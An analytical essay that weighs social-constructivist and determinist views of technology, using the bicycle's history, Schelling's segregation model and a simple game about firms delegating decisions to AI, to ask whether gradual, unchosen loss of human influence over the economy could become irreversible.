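# Structure, agency and lost control: whether outcomes nobody chose escape human direction

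## The dispute and its terms

Scholars of technology have long disagreed about how far people direct technological change and how far they merely adapt to it. Since the 1980s, most sociologists in the field have stressed that people direct it. They argue that inventors, buyers, firms and governments choose among possible designs, and that other choices would have produced other technologies. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up a different worry, that many such choices could add up to something nobody chose and nobody can undo.

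Suppose a furniture maker competes with a few dozen others. Its managers let an AI system pick timber suppliers because it finds cheaper ones than the purchasing staff did. The next year they let it set prices, then screen job applicants, then decide which factory gets new machinery. Each step saves money. The other furniture makers do the same, and so do the shippers, banks and retailers they deal with. After some years, wages make up only a small part of national income, households buy a shrinking share of what the economy produces, and AI systems make most of the decisions about what to build next. No manager wanted that economy, and many would prefer the old one. But a manager who hands the decisions back to human staff now pays more for timber than every rival and reacts more slowly when the market changes.

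Has anyone lost control? People made every choice in the story, and no machine disobeyed an order.

The furniture makers are hypothetical, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms to face this kind of pressure. They argue that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI seizing power. People and institutions following their own local incentives could be enough to cause this, and the loss could become effectively irreversible. They are forecasting a break with the past, since by their figures pay for labour has stayed near 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending holds fairly steady at around 70%.

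An obvious reply is that people always shape their technologies and will shape this one too. Serious research supports this reply, and much of that research goes back to a study of bicycles.

### How the bicycle got its shape

Social constructivism about technology is the view that social groups, interests and interpretations shape what a technology becomes, so that it could have turned out otherwise. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), argues for this view using the history of the bicycle. It shows that several designs were serious rivals in the 1880s. The familiar history instead traces a single line of progress from the "boneshaker" to the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, then to Lawson's Bicyclette and finally to the modern "safety" bicycle, with two low wheels. It treats all other designs as comical dead ends. Yet manufacturers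 sold some of these supposed dead ends, high-wheelers modified for safety, while the Bicyclette failed commercially.

To explain why some designs survived, they begin with "relevant social groups", meaning people or organisations, organised together or not, who all attach the same meaning to an artefact. The young men "of means and nerve" who rode the penny-farthing formed one such group and saw it as sporting equipment. Women, whom custom confined to tricycles, formed another. The anti-cyclists, who threw stones at riders and thrust sticks into their wheels, were also a relevant group, because they mattered to the bicycle's history even though they never wanted one. A feature of a machine becomes a problem only when some group has trouble with it. The penny-farthing's height was part of its appeal to young men showing off, but it deterred women in long skirts. *The Social Construction of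 Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, therefore treats the penny-farthing as two bicycles, the "Macho machine" and the "Unsafe machine".

Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" to mean both that people can understand the same artefact in different ways and that engineers can design it in different ways, with no single best design.

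The argument over a design ends in what they call closure, when the relevant groups stop seeing a problem, whether or not anyone has solved it. Sellers sometimes try to achieve this by persuasion alone. An advertisement for a high bicycle called the Facile promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that the height of the machine and the forward position of the rider made it dangerous. In other cases, the problem itself is redefined. Dunlop and other supporters of the air tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, which troubled riders of small-wheeled bicycles but not sporting cyclists on high wheels. Most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity, some because it seemed likely to slip on muddy roads, and the public laughed at how it looked. Then a racing bicycle fitted with air tyres outpaced every rival on the track, and both sportsmen and the public accepted the tyre as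 a solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible.

Pinch and Bijker insist that nothing made this ending necessary. One could argue that speed is not the most important thing about a bicycle, or that a race track is a poor test of a machine for ordinary roads. The process took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898. By the end, people understood without explanation that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond frame and air tyres.

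They leave the engineers' conversion to the air tyre for another occasion. More important here, they don't pursue the implications of their report that, soon after the tyre's first victories, no serious racer would compete on anything else. A racer who still found the tyre ugly could refuse it, but would lose. So the standard example of open choice in technology includes a period when competition left the participants rather little to decide.

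Constructivists differ in how much they claim. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, the philosopher Brey distinguishes a strong form, to which Pinch and Bijker belong, from a mild one. Strong constructivists refuse to explain a technology's success by its actual properties; they would say only that groups came to regard the air tyre as fast. Mild constructivists accept speed, cost and wear as causes alongside social ones. One reason to prefer the mild form is that it is hard to explain what happened on the race track without the tyre's real speed. The mild form is also enough for the reply about AI, because a technology can have real properties and still have been open to other designs.

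### Determinism, hard and soft

Constructivists argued against technological determinism, a family of views that stress how far technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. The label combines a claim about where technologies come from with one about their effects, and a person can hold either without the other. Few people accept the label, since critics mostly use it for positions they want to dismiss. The modern debate goes back to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist, as Smith recalls in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994).

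In their introduction to that collection, the historians Leo Marx and Merritt Roe Smith divide determinism into a hard and a soft form. Conley's *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)* summarizes the hard form as the view that the power to bring about change lies in the technology itself. Soft determinists place technology within a social, economic, political and cultural setting. In the case of the furniture makers, a hard determinist would say that once AI chose suppliers better than people did, the automated economy was bound to follow, whatever the country's laws and customs. A soft determinist would say that AI made delegation cheap, and that what followed depended on how firms compete, who owns them and what the law allows.

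Leo Marx also objected to sentences that treat a machine as if it could start historical change. His example, in a passage that The New Atlantis reproduced, is the stock claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern cities. He argued that such sentences divert attention from the economic and political relations that were responsible. "AI transformed the furniture trade" has the same fault, because it leaves out the managers who signed the contracts. Marx's correction is a good one, but naming the managers does not settle whether they had an alternative they could afford.

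People outside universities have never stopped talking about technology in deterministic terms. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary observes that scholars favour social shaping, while virtually every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as, at some level, out of control. His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video lecture in October 2025 on the threat of AI to workers. On Zachary's reading, Sanders regards AI as a force that acts on society from outside, with nobody in charge. Yet Sanders also called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and much higher taxes on the wealthy, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. He takes the technology's arrival as given but believes society can choose how to respond, a position closer to soft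 determinism than Zachary's criticism suggests.

Zachary also revives a complaint that the political theorist Langdon Winner made some 25 years ago. Winner granted that ideas like interpretive flexibility help historians reconstruct past choices, but found them "distinctly impotent" for matters now before us. The complaint is partly fair, since a manager who learns that the purchasing software could have been designed differently still has to meet this year's prices. Brey would answer that developers settle many of a technology's social effects during design, so studies of design can at least show where to intervene. That helps people who can intervene early enough, but is less useful to those who face the combined result of thousands of designs already in use.

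### Structure and agency

Sociologists have an older and broader version of this dispute, which is not limited to technology. Agency is a person's or group's capacity to act, and to have acted otherwise. Structure consists of the lasting rules, resources and relations that enable and limit what people do. Followers of Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, give structure priority and hold that society has properties that cannot be discovered by studying its members one by one. Methodological individualists, among them many economists, explain social outcomes by the decisions of the individuals involved. Much recent theory, including Anthony Giddens's, tries to show how people make the structures that constrain them.

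Constructivists about technology mostly emphasize agency, which Klein and Kleinman (2002) argue is a mistake in *The Social Construction of Technology*. They object that Pinch and Bijker picture society as a set of groups that negotiate as equals, with every relevant group taking part. Real groups differ in power and some are excluded, so a researcher who asks participants which groups mattered may never hear of the excluded ones. The approach also doesn't explain what enabled one group's interpretation to prevail. Bijker's fuller retelling of the bicycle's history in 1995 gave manufacturers a larger part and added Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. Klein and Kleinman take the difference between the two versions as a sign that asking participants does not reliably identify every group that mattered, and they question whether a longer list of actors explains the outcome any better.

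They define structures as "rules of play", formal or informal, that give some actors more resources and options than others. They accept that people made these rules, but at any given moment each actor faces them as external constraints.

Both halves of that position apply to the furniture makers. Under the rules they face, a firm that cannot cover its costs closes. Legislators, judges, lenders and shareholders created that rule through bankruptcy law, loan contracts and ownership rights, and in another society they might have created a different one. No single furniture maker can suspend it. The manager keeps full agency in the sense that refusal remains possible, but the structure determines the consequences of refusing. The constraints on the manager come from competition and law, not from hard determinism, and cheap AI makes it harder for a firm to act differently from its competitors.

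Klein and Kleinman say they are less interested in how structures develop than in their effects. Anyone who studies only the effects risks treating a rule as permanent because it is binding today.

### Three questions in one

People who argue about whether society controls its technology are often answering different questions:

- Could each technology have been otherwise?
- Did anyone choose the overall result?
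- Could people still change it?

Pinch and Bijker give good grounds for thinking the bicycle's design could have turned out differently. Racers wanted speed, Dunlop wanted less vibration, and producers hoped for women customers, but nobody planned or chose the standard machine that resulted. People could still change it. Makers were selling frames with springs in 1896, when the air tyre had largely prevailed, and Klein and Kleinman cite work on the mountain bike, which manufacturers redesigned continuously in the late twentieth century.

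Every AI system in the furniture economy could have been different; a buyer might have insisted on one that only recommends suppliers and leaves the decision to staff. No one chose the economy that resulted. Both points are also true of the safety bicycle, which few people regret. If the furniture economy is nonetheless a disaster, the difference must be whether people can still change it, and the history of the bicycle's design doesn't show whether they can.

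An outcome that people chose can also be irreversible. Zachary retells how a 1939 letter, which Leo Szilard largely wrote and Albert Einstein signed, helped to start the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The government chose to build the bomb and succeeded. Einstein came to deeply regret signing the letter, but he could not undo the bomb's invention.

So a constructivist and a believer in gradual disempowerment can agree about every machine and every purchase and still disagree about what matters most. Both can accept that people made the individual choices and that nobody chose their combined result, though the constructivist may still expect people to put it right. They disagree about correctability, meaning whether the people affected can notice an unwanted outcome and change it without giving up too much. The answer may also depend on who tries to change it. A furniture maker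 who would have to give up the firm to reverse the outcome cannot in practice do so, but a parliament that can bind every furniture maker at once may be able to, if its members notice in time and foreign rivals do not take over the trade.

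## What studies of single technologies can and cannot show

A parliament that wanted to act on the furniture economy would need to know what was driving it. Many historians and sociologists of technology would answer that only people were. By 1997, as Brey noted, these constructivists had produced dozens of books and hundreds of articles, most of them case studies of how particular technologies came about.

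Scholars who studied single technologies were reacting against an earlier generation, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Lewis Mumford had written of "the Machine", which people serve as cogs, and Jacques Ellul of "la technique", a demand for whatever works best, which puts pressure on people's choices but doesn't remove them. Winner, too, had discussed technology as something autonomous. Dafoe summed up the later scholars' criticism as "You don't see the machine in the room." When they examined the history in detail, they found people with ideas and interests making decisions.

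No single author states the argument in quite this form, but it comes to something like this:

1. Researchers who follow a technology's development closely find people making decisions that could have gone another way.
2. They never find a force that moves the technology along apart from those people.
3. If there were such a force, close study would reveal it.
4. So autonomous technology is an illusion, and people direct technological change.

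To conclude that people direct technological change, constructivists need two assumptions, both doubtful. The first, which they seldom state, is that close study would reveal any force outside human control that was driving the change. The second is that whoever makes every decision in a process thereby directs it.

There is good evidence that people make decisions about technology and could make different ones, and the bicycle is only one of hundreds of cases. *Technological inevitability* (2008) argues against determinism from technologies that failed, such as the water mill in the ancient world and Betamax, Sony's format for home video recorders. Water mills later spread across medieval Europe, so their slow start is evidence against a fixed timetable, but hardly evidence that their eventual success was avoidable. Betamax lost to VHS, a rival cassette that did much the same job. A historian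 of the companies involved sees a contest that either format could have won. Another historian, who asks whether millions of households would buy some kind of video recorder in the 1980s, sees an almost certain outcome. Their answers don't conflict, because they describe the same events at different scales.

### Scale and method

In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa reviewed ten years of writing on technology and suggested that scale accounts for much of the disagreement about determinism. Philosophers of technology were the most enthusiastic determinists. Business historians stressed how technology had shaped the modern corporation, while labour historians documented workers who blunted, altered or rejected what managers tried to introduce. But Misa's main argument was that writers who take a large-scale view, whatever their discipline, are the ones who let "the Machine" make history. He wrote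 that such a role for it "is not possible" in small-scale studies.

If Misa is right, constructivists cannot assume that close study would reveal an autonomous technology if one existed. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If researchers who study a technology closely would find only people making decisions, whether or not some larger process was also at work, then the probability of that finding is close to 1 in either case. Each case study that reports it therefore adds equally little evidence about whether such a process exists.

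Misa also criticized the large-scale writers for assuming that people act rationally and that their actions serve a function, assumptions that quickly lead to determinism. A historian who covers three centuries in one volume can make a disorderly process look like an orderly advance by leaving out everyone who lost. Brey (2003), who quotes Misa in *Theorizing Modernity and Technology*, agrees that most theories of modern society have these faults but denies that large-scale work must have them, since a theorist can describe structures that limit what people do without determining it.

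A pattern in what scholars conclude doesn't show which of them are right. Perhaps writers who study technology from a distance imagine forces, or perhaps studying it closely makes real forces hard to see. Scholars who already believe in individual choice may also prefer methods that bring it out. Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell hoping to explain long-run trends, and learned there that this was technological determinism and that nobody serious believed in it.

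Dafoe's 2015 reply, *On Technological Determinism*, argues that constructivist and determinist claims can each be valid at their own scale, because a pattern can emerge at one scale and be invisible at another. In the interview, Dafoe gave examples of patterns that need explaining. Archaeologists generally find simpler societies the deeper they dig. The tallest buildings get taller, the fastest transport gets faster, and it is hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power. People did not want every such trend. Farming spread even though, according to evidence Dafoe cites, it left many people less healthy for thousands of years after its invention.

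Traffic jams show how a pattern can exist without appearing in any of its parts. On a crowded motorway one driver brakes, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and some way back the cars stop. Drivers at the front of the stopped patch pull away while others join at the rear, so the jam moves backwards along the road although no car in it does. A researcher riding in one car would record a series of sensible decisions but miss the backward movement, which an observer in a helicopter would see at once. Yet the jam consists only of drivers and their cars, and no separate force moves it.

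Dafoe uses the tides as an analogy. In his analogy, one group of scientists explains the movement of water by wind, and another by the impact of thrown rocks. Then an eccentric returns from travelling the world and reports that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. Nobody can say how the Moon could pull on water, but the other scientists would be wrong to dismiss the report, because the pattern is real and neither wind nor rocks explain it. Something similar happened before Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687. Galileo thought the Earth's own motion caused the tides, and he was astonished that Johannes Kepler believed in the Moon's power over the sea.

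The analogy makes the case for large-scale history look stronger than it is. Anyone who doubted the Moon's influence on tides could check it daily on many coasts. Human history offers few independent trials, since most societies of the last few centuries were in contact with one another. Few theories of history predict anything as accurately as tide tables predict tides. Dafoe has shown that constructivists' close studies can't rule out large-scale patterns, but each proposed pattern still needs its own evidence.

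### Too general or too large

The complaint that nobody sees the machine in the room was partly right, and a distinction from Brey's 2003 essay helps show which part. Scholars call a subject "macro" either because it is large or because it is abstract, which are different properties. A large thing contains smaller things as parts, as an economy contains firms. An abstract thing is a general type with specific instances, as "vehicle" covers bicycles and trains. "The modern self" is more abstract than the protest marches at George W. Bush's inauguration, but it is smaller, because each march involved many selves.

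Close study of a single technology gives us good reason to stop treating technology in general as an actor, but no reason to leave out markets. A visitor to a workplace can find a particular lathe or program, but not technology as such, because that is an abstraction. Constructivists are right that such an abstraction can't make anyone do anything. The visitor can't see a whole market either, but that is because it extends far beyond the workplace. In a furniture maker's purchasing office, a visitor would find two managers, a screen and a list of timber prices. Ignoring those prices would be ruinous because of the costs of rivals in other towns, whom the visitor can't observe from the office.

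Brey argues that even small-scale explanations need the larger social setting, and he complains that scholars who opened the "black box" of technology then treated society as another black box. To explain why the penny-farthing attracted certain young men, a historian probably has to say something about masculinity in late nineteenth-century England. Banks, power grids and communications networks also link people who never meet, so a researcher who follows only the participants in one place will miss much of what connects them.

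Brey also describes how the two scales can be joined. Paul Rosen studied why manufacturers kept changing the design of mountain bikes, and related this to a broad shift, beginning around 1970, from standardized mass production towards more flexible production. To connect them, Rosen had to study the levels in between, including the cycle industry and its advertising. The wider shift helps to explain why so many firms wanted new designs at the same time, while an account of one firm's designers would explain why a bicycle had a particular frame.

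Dafoe also reviewed how scholars use the word "determinism", taking the twenty articles that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*). Dafoe holds that the label is used mostly by critics, and a sample of 60 articles is large enough to test that claim for these journals. The sample is weak evidence about what scholars elsewhere believe, because all three journals serve a single field. Counting critics also cannot show that they are right.

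### From every part to the whole

A constructivist could drop the claim that close study would reveal any larger force, and rely only on the finding that people made every decision. Would that finding show that people directed the result? According to Brey, strong constructivism seems to imply that society determines every event, and that every event is "therefore within social control".

That "therefore" is a fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of every part must be true of the whole. At a concert, anyone who stands up gets a better view, but if everyone stands, the view is about as good as before and everyone is less comfortable. Each person chose to stand, but nobody chose the combined result. The fact that every person has a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother. Likewise, the fact that someone made each decision doesn't mean that someone made the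 outcome.

A constructivist might answer that people chose the outcome as a group. Groups can do this. Members of a parliament may amend a bill clause by clause, but they then vote on the entire text, and a majority can reject it. Some properties of parts also carry over to the whole, so a bridge made entirely of steel parts is a steel bridge. Whether "chosen" carries over depends on how people's decisions are connected, and in particular on whether anyone could see the combined result and had the power to refuse it. Members of parliament are in that position, but no furniture maker ever was, because each had only to approve a cheaper way to buy timber.

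An article published by the American Historical Association (2014) makes a similar leap when it cites the human causes of technology against the popular belief that technology changes and people merely react. Technology does have human causes, and the article adds that without them "it would have no history". But people can be the only cause of a change without directing it, as English speakers were when they changed how they pronounced nearly all of their long vowels between about 1400 and 1700.

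Accepting this does not require believing in social forces that exist apart from individuals. An economist who thinks that every fact about a market comes down to what buyers and sellers do can still say that none of them set the price. The claim therefore does not depend on whether society is more than its members, the question that divided Durkheim's followers from the methodological individualists.

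Determinists are prone to the opposite mistake, the fallacy of division. They reason that because nobody chose the whole, nobody really chose the parts. But a manager who signed a contract chose to sign it, even if nobody planned the economy that followed. The vendor who left out an option for human approval and the legislators who voted down a rule requiring one also made choices.

### Patterns need mechanisms

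Constructivists can argue that a large-scale pattern explains nothing until someone identifies the mechanism that produces it. This is a better answer than saying they looked closely and saw no Machine. Dafoe offers Moore's law, the steady exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, as a trend that people could forecast years ahead. But the chip industry also published shared roadmaps with targets, and firms invested to meet them. A graph of transistor counts alone can't show whether people were unable to stop the trend or were working hard to keep it going.

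In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe concedes that a missing mechanism is "a challenge" for the large-scale theorist, though not a reason to dismiss the pattern entirely. The tides show what a mechanism adds. The eccentric's rule is that water stands highest when the Moon is overhead, yet most coasts have another high tide about twelve hours later, when the Moon is on the other side of the Earth. Newton's theory explains both high tides, because the Moon pulls hardest on the nearest water, less on the centre of the Earth and least on the water on the far side, so the ocean bulges in two places. The theory also explains why tides are larger at new and full moon, when the Sun lines up with the Moon. Without a mechanism, the eccentric can't tell when the rule will fail. That matters more in history than in oceanography, because people who want to change an outcome need to know what would break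 the pattern.

Dafoe gives an example from AI in which the mechanism is fairly clear. Researchers had important ideas for training neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, long before those ideas had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing was cheap enough for any doctoral student to run experiments, somebody was much more likely to make the breakthroughs. Suppose, for illustration, that each research group has a 2% chance of finding the method in a given year, independently of the others. With five groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 200 groups, it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Any group can give up, and each will probably fail. A historian who spent the year in one of those 200 laboratories would therefore see mostly luck and stubbornness, even though the discovery was close to certain.

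The 98% figure depends on the groups being independent. If all 200 bought their chips from one company, that company could prevent the discovery by refusing to sell to any of them. A determinist who names a mechanism thus gives opponents a claim to test and perhaps a way to prevent the outcome. Dafoe proposes a more general mechanism, economic and military competition, which penalizes groups that turn down a useful technology.

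### Inevitability as an excuse

Constructivists also object to determinism on political grounds. They say that calling a technology inevitable excuses the people who decide on it. Dafoe reports that critics raise this objection about artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They say that calling it inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else. Dotson (2015) describes the antidemocratic slant of determinism as already well recognized among scholars of technology, and extends the analysis to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley doctrine that inventors should not need permission to try something.

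The early web fits the pattern. Writing in Technology and Society, Zachary recalls that in the mid-1990s its promoters presented its benefits as automatic and its spread as inevitable. Laws passed during Bill Clinton's presidency largely freed the leading web companies from taxes and from liability for harmful content. People chose to write and pass those laws, and the web might have spread under stricter ones too. If so, its inevitability was no reason to exempt the companies.

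The political objection doesn't refute determinism, because a belief can be convenient for the powerful and still be true. But it makes the question more important, because believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. A furniture maker who is sure that every rival will automate, for example, has a reason to automate first. Dafoe replies that some systems fully counteract a push in one direction, and that reformers who don't know this will waste their effort. On this view, reformers need an accurate account of the obstacles more than encouragement.

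Both concerns call for the same kind of evidence. When a manager says "We had no choice", an outsider can check whether any comparable firm refused and what happened to it. If several refused and prospered, the manager is making an excuse. If all the firms that refused closed within two years, the constraint was real, and the people to question next are those who could have changed the terms on which the firms competed.

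### Winner's critique and the replies

Winner (1993), who shared constructivists' interest in politics, made the sharpest attack on constructivism within the study of technology. In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he credited constructivists with empirical rigour and with questioning the arbitrary line between the social and the technical, but he wrote that the black box they had opened was "remarkably hollow".

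Winner made four charges against constructivists. They say almost nothing about the consequences of technical choices. They concentrate on relevant groups and so overlook people who are affected by a technology but had no part in making it. They ignore deeper cultural or economic dynamics, and whatever may be autonomous in technology itself. They also refuse to judge, which in practice means accepting the status quo and its injustices.

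The charges about consequences and missing groups apply to the case of the furniture makers. A constructivist history of the purchasing software would follow its designers, its vendors and the firms that bought it, and would probably end when the product settled into a standard form. The purchasing clerks who lost their jobs might appear briefly or not at all. The history would end years before household income fell, although that fall is what worries people about the furniture economy.

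*Anti anticonstructivism or laying the fears of a Langdon Winner to rest* (1994), published soon afterwards in reply, argues that hostility to constructivism does more damage than constructivism itself. It also claims that Winner mistook a new approach for the end of intellectual life and was too pessimistic about science. Even if that describes Winner's mood fairly, it doesn't affect the charge about consequences, which depends on what the case studies contain. The dispute doesn't seem to have damaged Winner's standing in the field, which later awarded him the Bernal Prize for distinguished contributions.

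Brey judged that all four charges were mostly accurate when Winner made them, but that only the one about deeper dynamics is a criticism of the constructivists' method. The other three are about scope. A study meant to explain a design has not failed because it leaves out the design's effects. This is a reasonable defence of the case studies, but leaving out effects limits their use in answering fears about AI, which are largely about effects.

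By the time Brey wrote, constructivists had begun to widen their scope. Eduardo Aibar proposed that researchers also describe the knowledge, values and goals of groups that had failed to get a hearing. Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour looked for the "script" in a design, meaning the expectations about users that its makers build into it. For example, Latour described how a heavy weight on a hotel key gets guests to leave the key at the desk. Researchers can also ask which users a script fits badly. Consequences that no group intended or foresaw remained difficult to explain, though mild constructivists can accept them because they grant that technologies have effects. Strong constructivists trace every effect to social choices, so it is hard to see how, in their view, an effect could be wholly unintended.

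Bijker, a leading strong constructivist, partly addressed this problem in 1995, using the example of fluorescent lighting. The groups involved had different ideas of what a fluorescent lamp should be, and eventually settled on one that gave an intense light resembling daylight. To work with it, they had to adopt new theories, goals and practices. Bijker wrote that after investing so much, people cannot easily change what an artefact means to them, and that, "naively spoken", the artefact may then determine social development. He still attributed this to people's commitments, not to the lamp. But he accepted that people can make something together and then find it hard to change, which is most of what someone who believes in gradual disempowerment needs him to accept.

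Bijker also hoped that case studies would encourage democratic control by showing citizens that technologies could have developed differently. Brey found no convincing evidence that they had done so, and cited Sheila Jasanoff's examples of powerful groups using constructivist research to promote their own interests. A company can use such research to argue that a harmful product's meaning is open to interpretation as easily as the product's victims can use it to argue that a better product was possible.

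The case studies show that the people making decisions had real alternatives. A forecaster who says that AI leaves nobody any choice is wrong about the vendor, the manager and the legislator. Others claim more carefully that all of these people can choose and still fail to control the combined result. To answer the constructivists, they need to explain how one manager's purchase changes the next manager's options, and what it would take to break that connection. Without that explanation, the claim that "the economy will automate itself" only restates Mumford's idea of the Machine.

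## How separate choices add up to results nobody chose

One manager's purchase can narrow the next manager's options, whether or not the two of them notice. Sociologists studied the unnoticed cases first.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why people who act with a purpose so often get results they did not foresee. He named five reasons:

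- People may lack the knowledge they would need. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs in 1928 as safe gases for refrigerators, and chemists did not realise until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.
- They may misjudge the situation. In 1902 the French administrators of Hanoi paid residents for every rat's tail they handed in. Some residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, so that the rats could breed.
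- They may want an immediate result so badly that they ignore later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Farmers on the American Great Plains ploughed up grassland to grow wheat, and in the drought of the 1930s the bare soil blew away.
- Their values may demand an act whatever follows from it. Some Protestants worked hard and lived plainly as a religious duty, grew rich, and found that riches undermined plain living.
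- A prediction may change what people do. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer and wealth more concentrated, and this encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process.

The examples about Protestants and Marx are Merton's own. He didn't think ignorance was always a fault, since anyone who tried to foresee every consequence would have no time to act. A forecaster who warns about AI would presumably want the prediction to defeat itself, as Marx's did.

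Merton's list explains why people fail to anticipate some results, but people foresee many other unwanted results. Later social scientists blurred this difference by writing "unintended" where Merton had written "unanticipated". In *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015), the political scientist Frank de Zwart argues that this habit hides cases in which people expect an effect without aiming at it. A patient who agrees to chemotherapy expects to lose her hair. A government that closes a coal mine expects some miners to lose their jobs. If a minister later calls the job losses "unintended", the word is accurate but wrongly suggests that nobody expected them.

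With de Zwart's distinction in hand, unchosen outcomes can be sorted by who knew about them and who could have prevented them:

- Nobody foresaw the outcome, as with CFCs before 1974.
- People foresaw it, but none of them could avoid it alone. Every skipper in a fishing port may know that the cod are running out, and a skipper who stays ashore only leaves more cod for the others.
- Somebody foresaw it, could have avoided it, and accepted it as the price of something else, as the government did with the mine.

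Research can prevent the damage from a new gas, but it will not save the cod, because the skippers already know that overfishing depletes them. People also differ in their power to prevent the same outcome. A single skipper cannot save the cod, but a government that controls the fishing grounds and sets no limit on catches has accepted their loss.

### Twelve houses round a lake

The economist Thomas Schelling built the best-known model of how mild preferences can produce a stark result. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he recognised that organisations cause some segregation and studied the part that comes from "the interplay of individual choices". He began with pencil and paper, placing plus signs and zeros along a line (Hayes, 2013).

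A small version with simplified rules shows the mechanism. Twelve houses stand in a circle, and each holds a household that is either a plus or a zero. A household is content if at least two of its four nearest neighbours, two on each side, are of its own kind. A discontented household moves to the nearest gap between houses where it would be content, and the others shift along to make room.

| Stage | Houses in order round the lake | Discontented households |
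|---|---|---|
| Start | + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | none |
| A zero household replaces the first plus | 0 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 2 |
| After one move | 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 3 |
| After two moves | 0 0 0 0 + + + 0 + 0 + 0 | 2 |
| After three moves | 0 0 0 0 + + + + 0 0 + 0 | 2 |
| After four moves | 0 0 0 0 + + + + + 0 0 0 | none |

At the start, plus and zero households alternate, and everyone has two similar neighbours out of four. One plus household leaves the area and a zero household takes its house. The plus households two doors away on either side now have only one similar neighbour each. One of them moves past two houses to settle next to another plus. Its arrival leaves a nearby zero household with three pluses among its four neighbours, so that household moves too. Four moves after the change of tenant, all the pluses live together, as do all the zeros, and nobody wants to move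 again. The average share of similar neighbours has risen from 50% to 75%, although no household required more than half.

The result depends on the details. The circle might have settled differently if the discontented households had moved in another order. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) lists features that researchers can change, such as how crowded the area is, how many similar neighbours people want and how they find a new home. It focuses on the starting layout and the procedure for moving.

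Most computer versions use a grid. Runestone Academy's *Schelling's Model* describes one in which about 10% of the houses are empty, each house has eight neighbours, and a household is content if at least two of them are similar. If the households start in random places, each neighbouring house has about a 45% chance of holding a similar household. The chance of having fewer than two is 0.55⁸ + 8 × 0.45 × 0.55⁷, or about 6%, so about 94% of households start out content in a mixed town. If people wanted three similar neighbours out of eight, still well under half, about 22% would be discontented at the start. When they move, they change the surroundings of people who had been content, both in the place they leave and in the place they join.

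All twelve households in the circle end up content with a separation they didn't seek. The circle therefore doesn't fit the description in *The Schelling Model* (2012), a web page that praises the model for showing how individual actions can lead to outcomes "which nobody wants". Economists have since found, though, that segregation can arise even among people who would all strictly prefer an even mix.

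According to the same page, the model has nothing to do with how racial segregation actually arose in America, where legislators, lenders and landlords enforced it. Schelling's model shows that a divided town isn't proof that its residents wanted division, though it cannot show that any particular town became divided innocently. It also shows that predictions of where people will end up living could be badly wrong if they are based on a survey of those people's preferences.

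### A hundred firms that can see ahead

The households round the lake looked only at their nearest neighbours. A simple game shows that people who could see the whole pattern would not necessarily do better.

Suppose that 100 firms each decide whether to hand their decisions to AI. Delegating earns a firm 3 units of profit but costs every firm, including itself, 0.05 units, because households lose wages they would have spent on the firms' products. If *k* of the other firms have delegated, a firm that refuses gets −0.05*k*, and a firm that delegates gets 3 − 0.05(*k* + 1), or 2.95 − 0.05*k*. Each firm is therefore better off by 2.95 if it delegates, whatever the others do.

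If no firm delegates, each stays at zero. If all 100 delegate, each ends up with 3 − 100 × 0.05, or −2. Each decision to delegate adds 3 to the profits of the firm that makes it and takes 0.05 from every firm, including that one. The group loses 5 in total, of which 4.95 falls on the other 99 firms.

Delegation looks like a success for much of the process. The first firm to delegate gains 2.95, and those that have delegated stay ahead of where they started until 60 firms have delegated. Throughout that period, consultants could publish honest case studies of satisfied clients.

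Even if every manager believed a perfect forecast that universal delegation would leave each firm at −2, and regretted that result, they would all still delegate. A manager who expects the other 99 firms to delegate must choose between −2 for delegating and −4.95 for not delegating.

A binding agreement would solve the problem. If all 100 firms agree not to delegate, each ends at zero, 2 better than if they all delegate. But a promise alone is not enough, since each firm would still gain 2.95 by breaking it. The agreement needs a penalty larger than 2.95 and someone with the power to collect it.

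The agreement also needs enough members. Suppose only some of the firms can sign, perhaps because the rest are abroad, and all the outsiders delegate. With 60 signers, each signer ends at −0.05 × 40 = −2, the same as with no agreement. With 61, each signer ends at −1.95, a gain of 0.05, while each outsider ends at 1.05. The agreement now helps its members slightly and outsiders a great deal, so every firm would rather leave signing to the others. The furniture makers' parliament would face the same difficulty with foreign rivals.

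These results depend on numbers chosen for illustration. If each delegation cost every firm 0.02 instead of 0.05, each firm would be 1 better off when all of them delegated, and there would be no collective loss to prevent. Nobody has measured the equivalent figures for AI, and someone who doubts that automation will reduce total spending can reject the game's premise.

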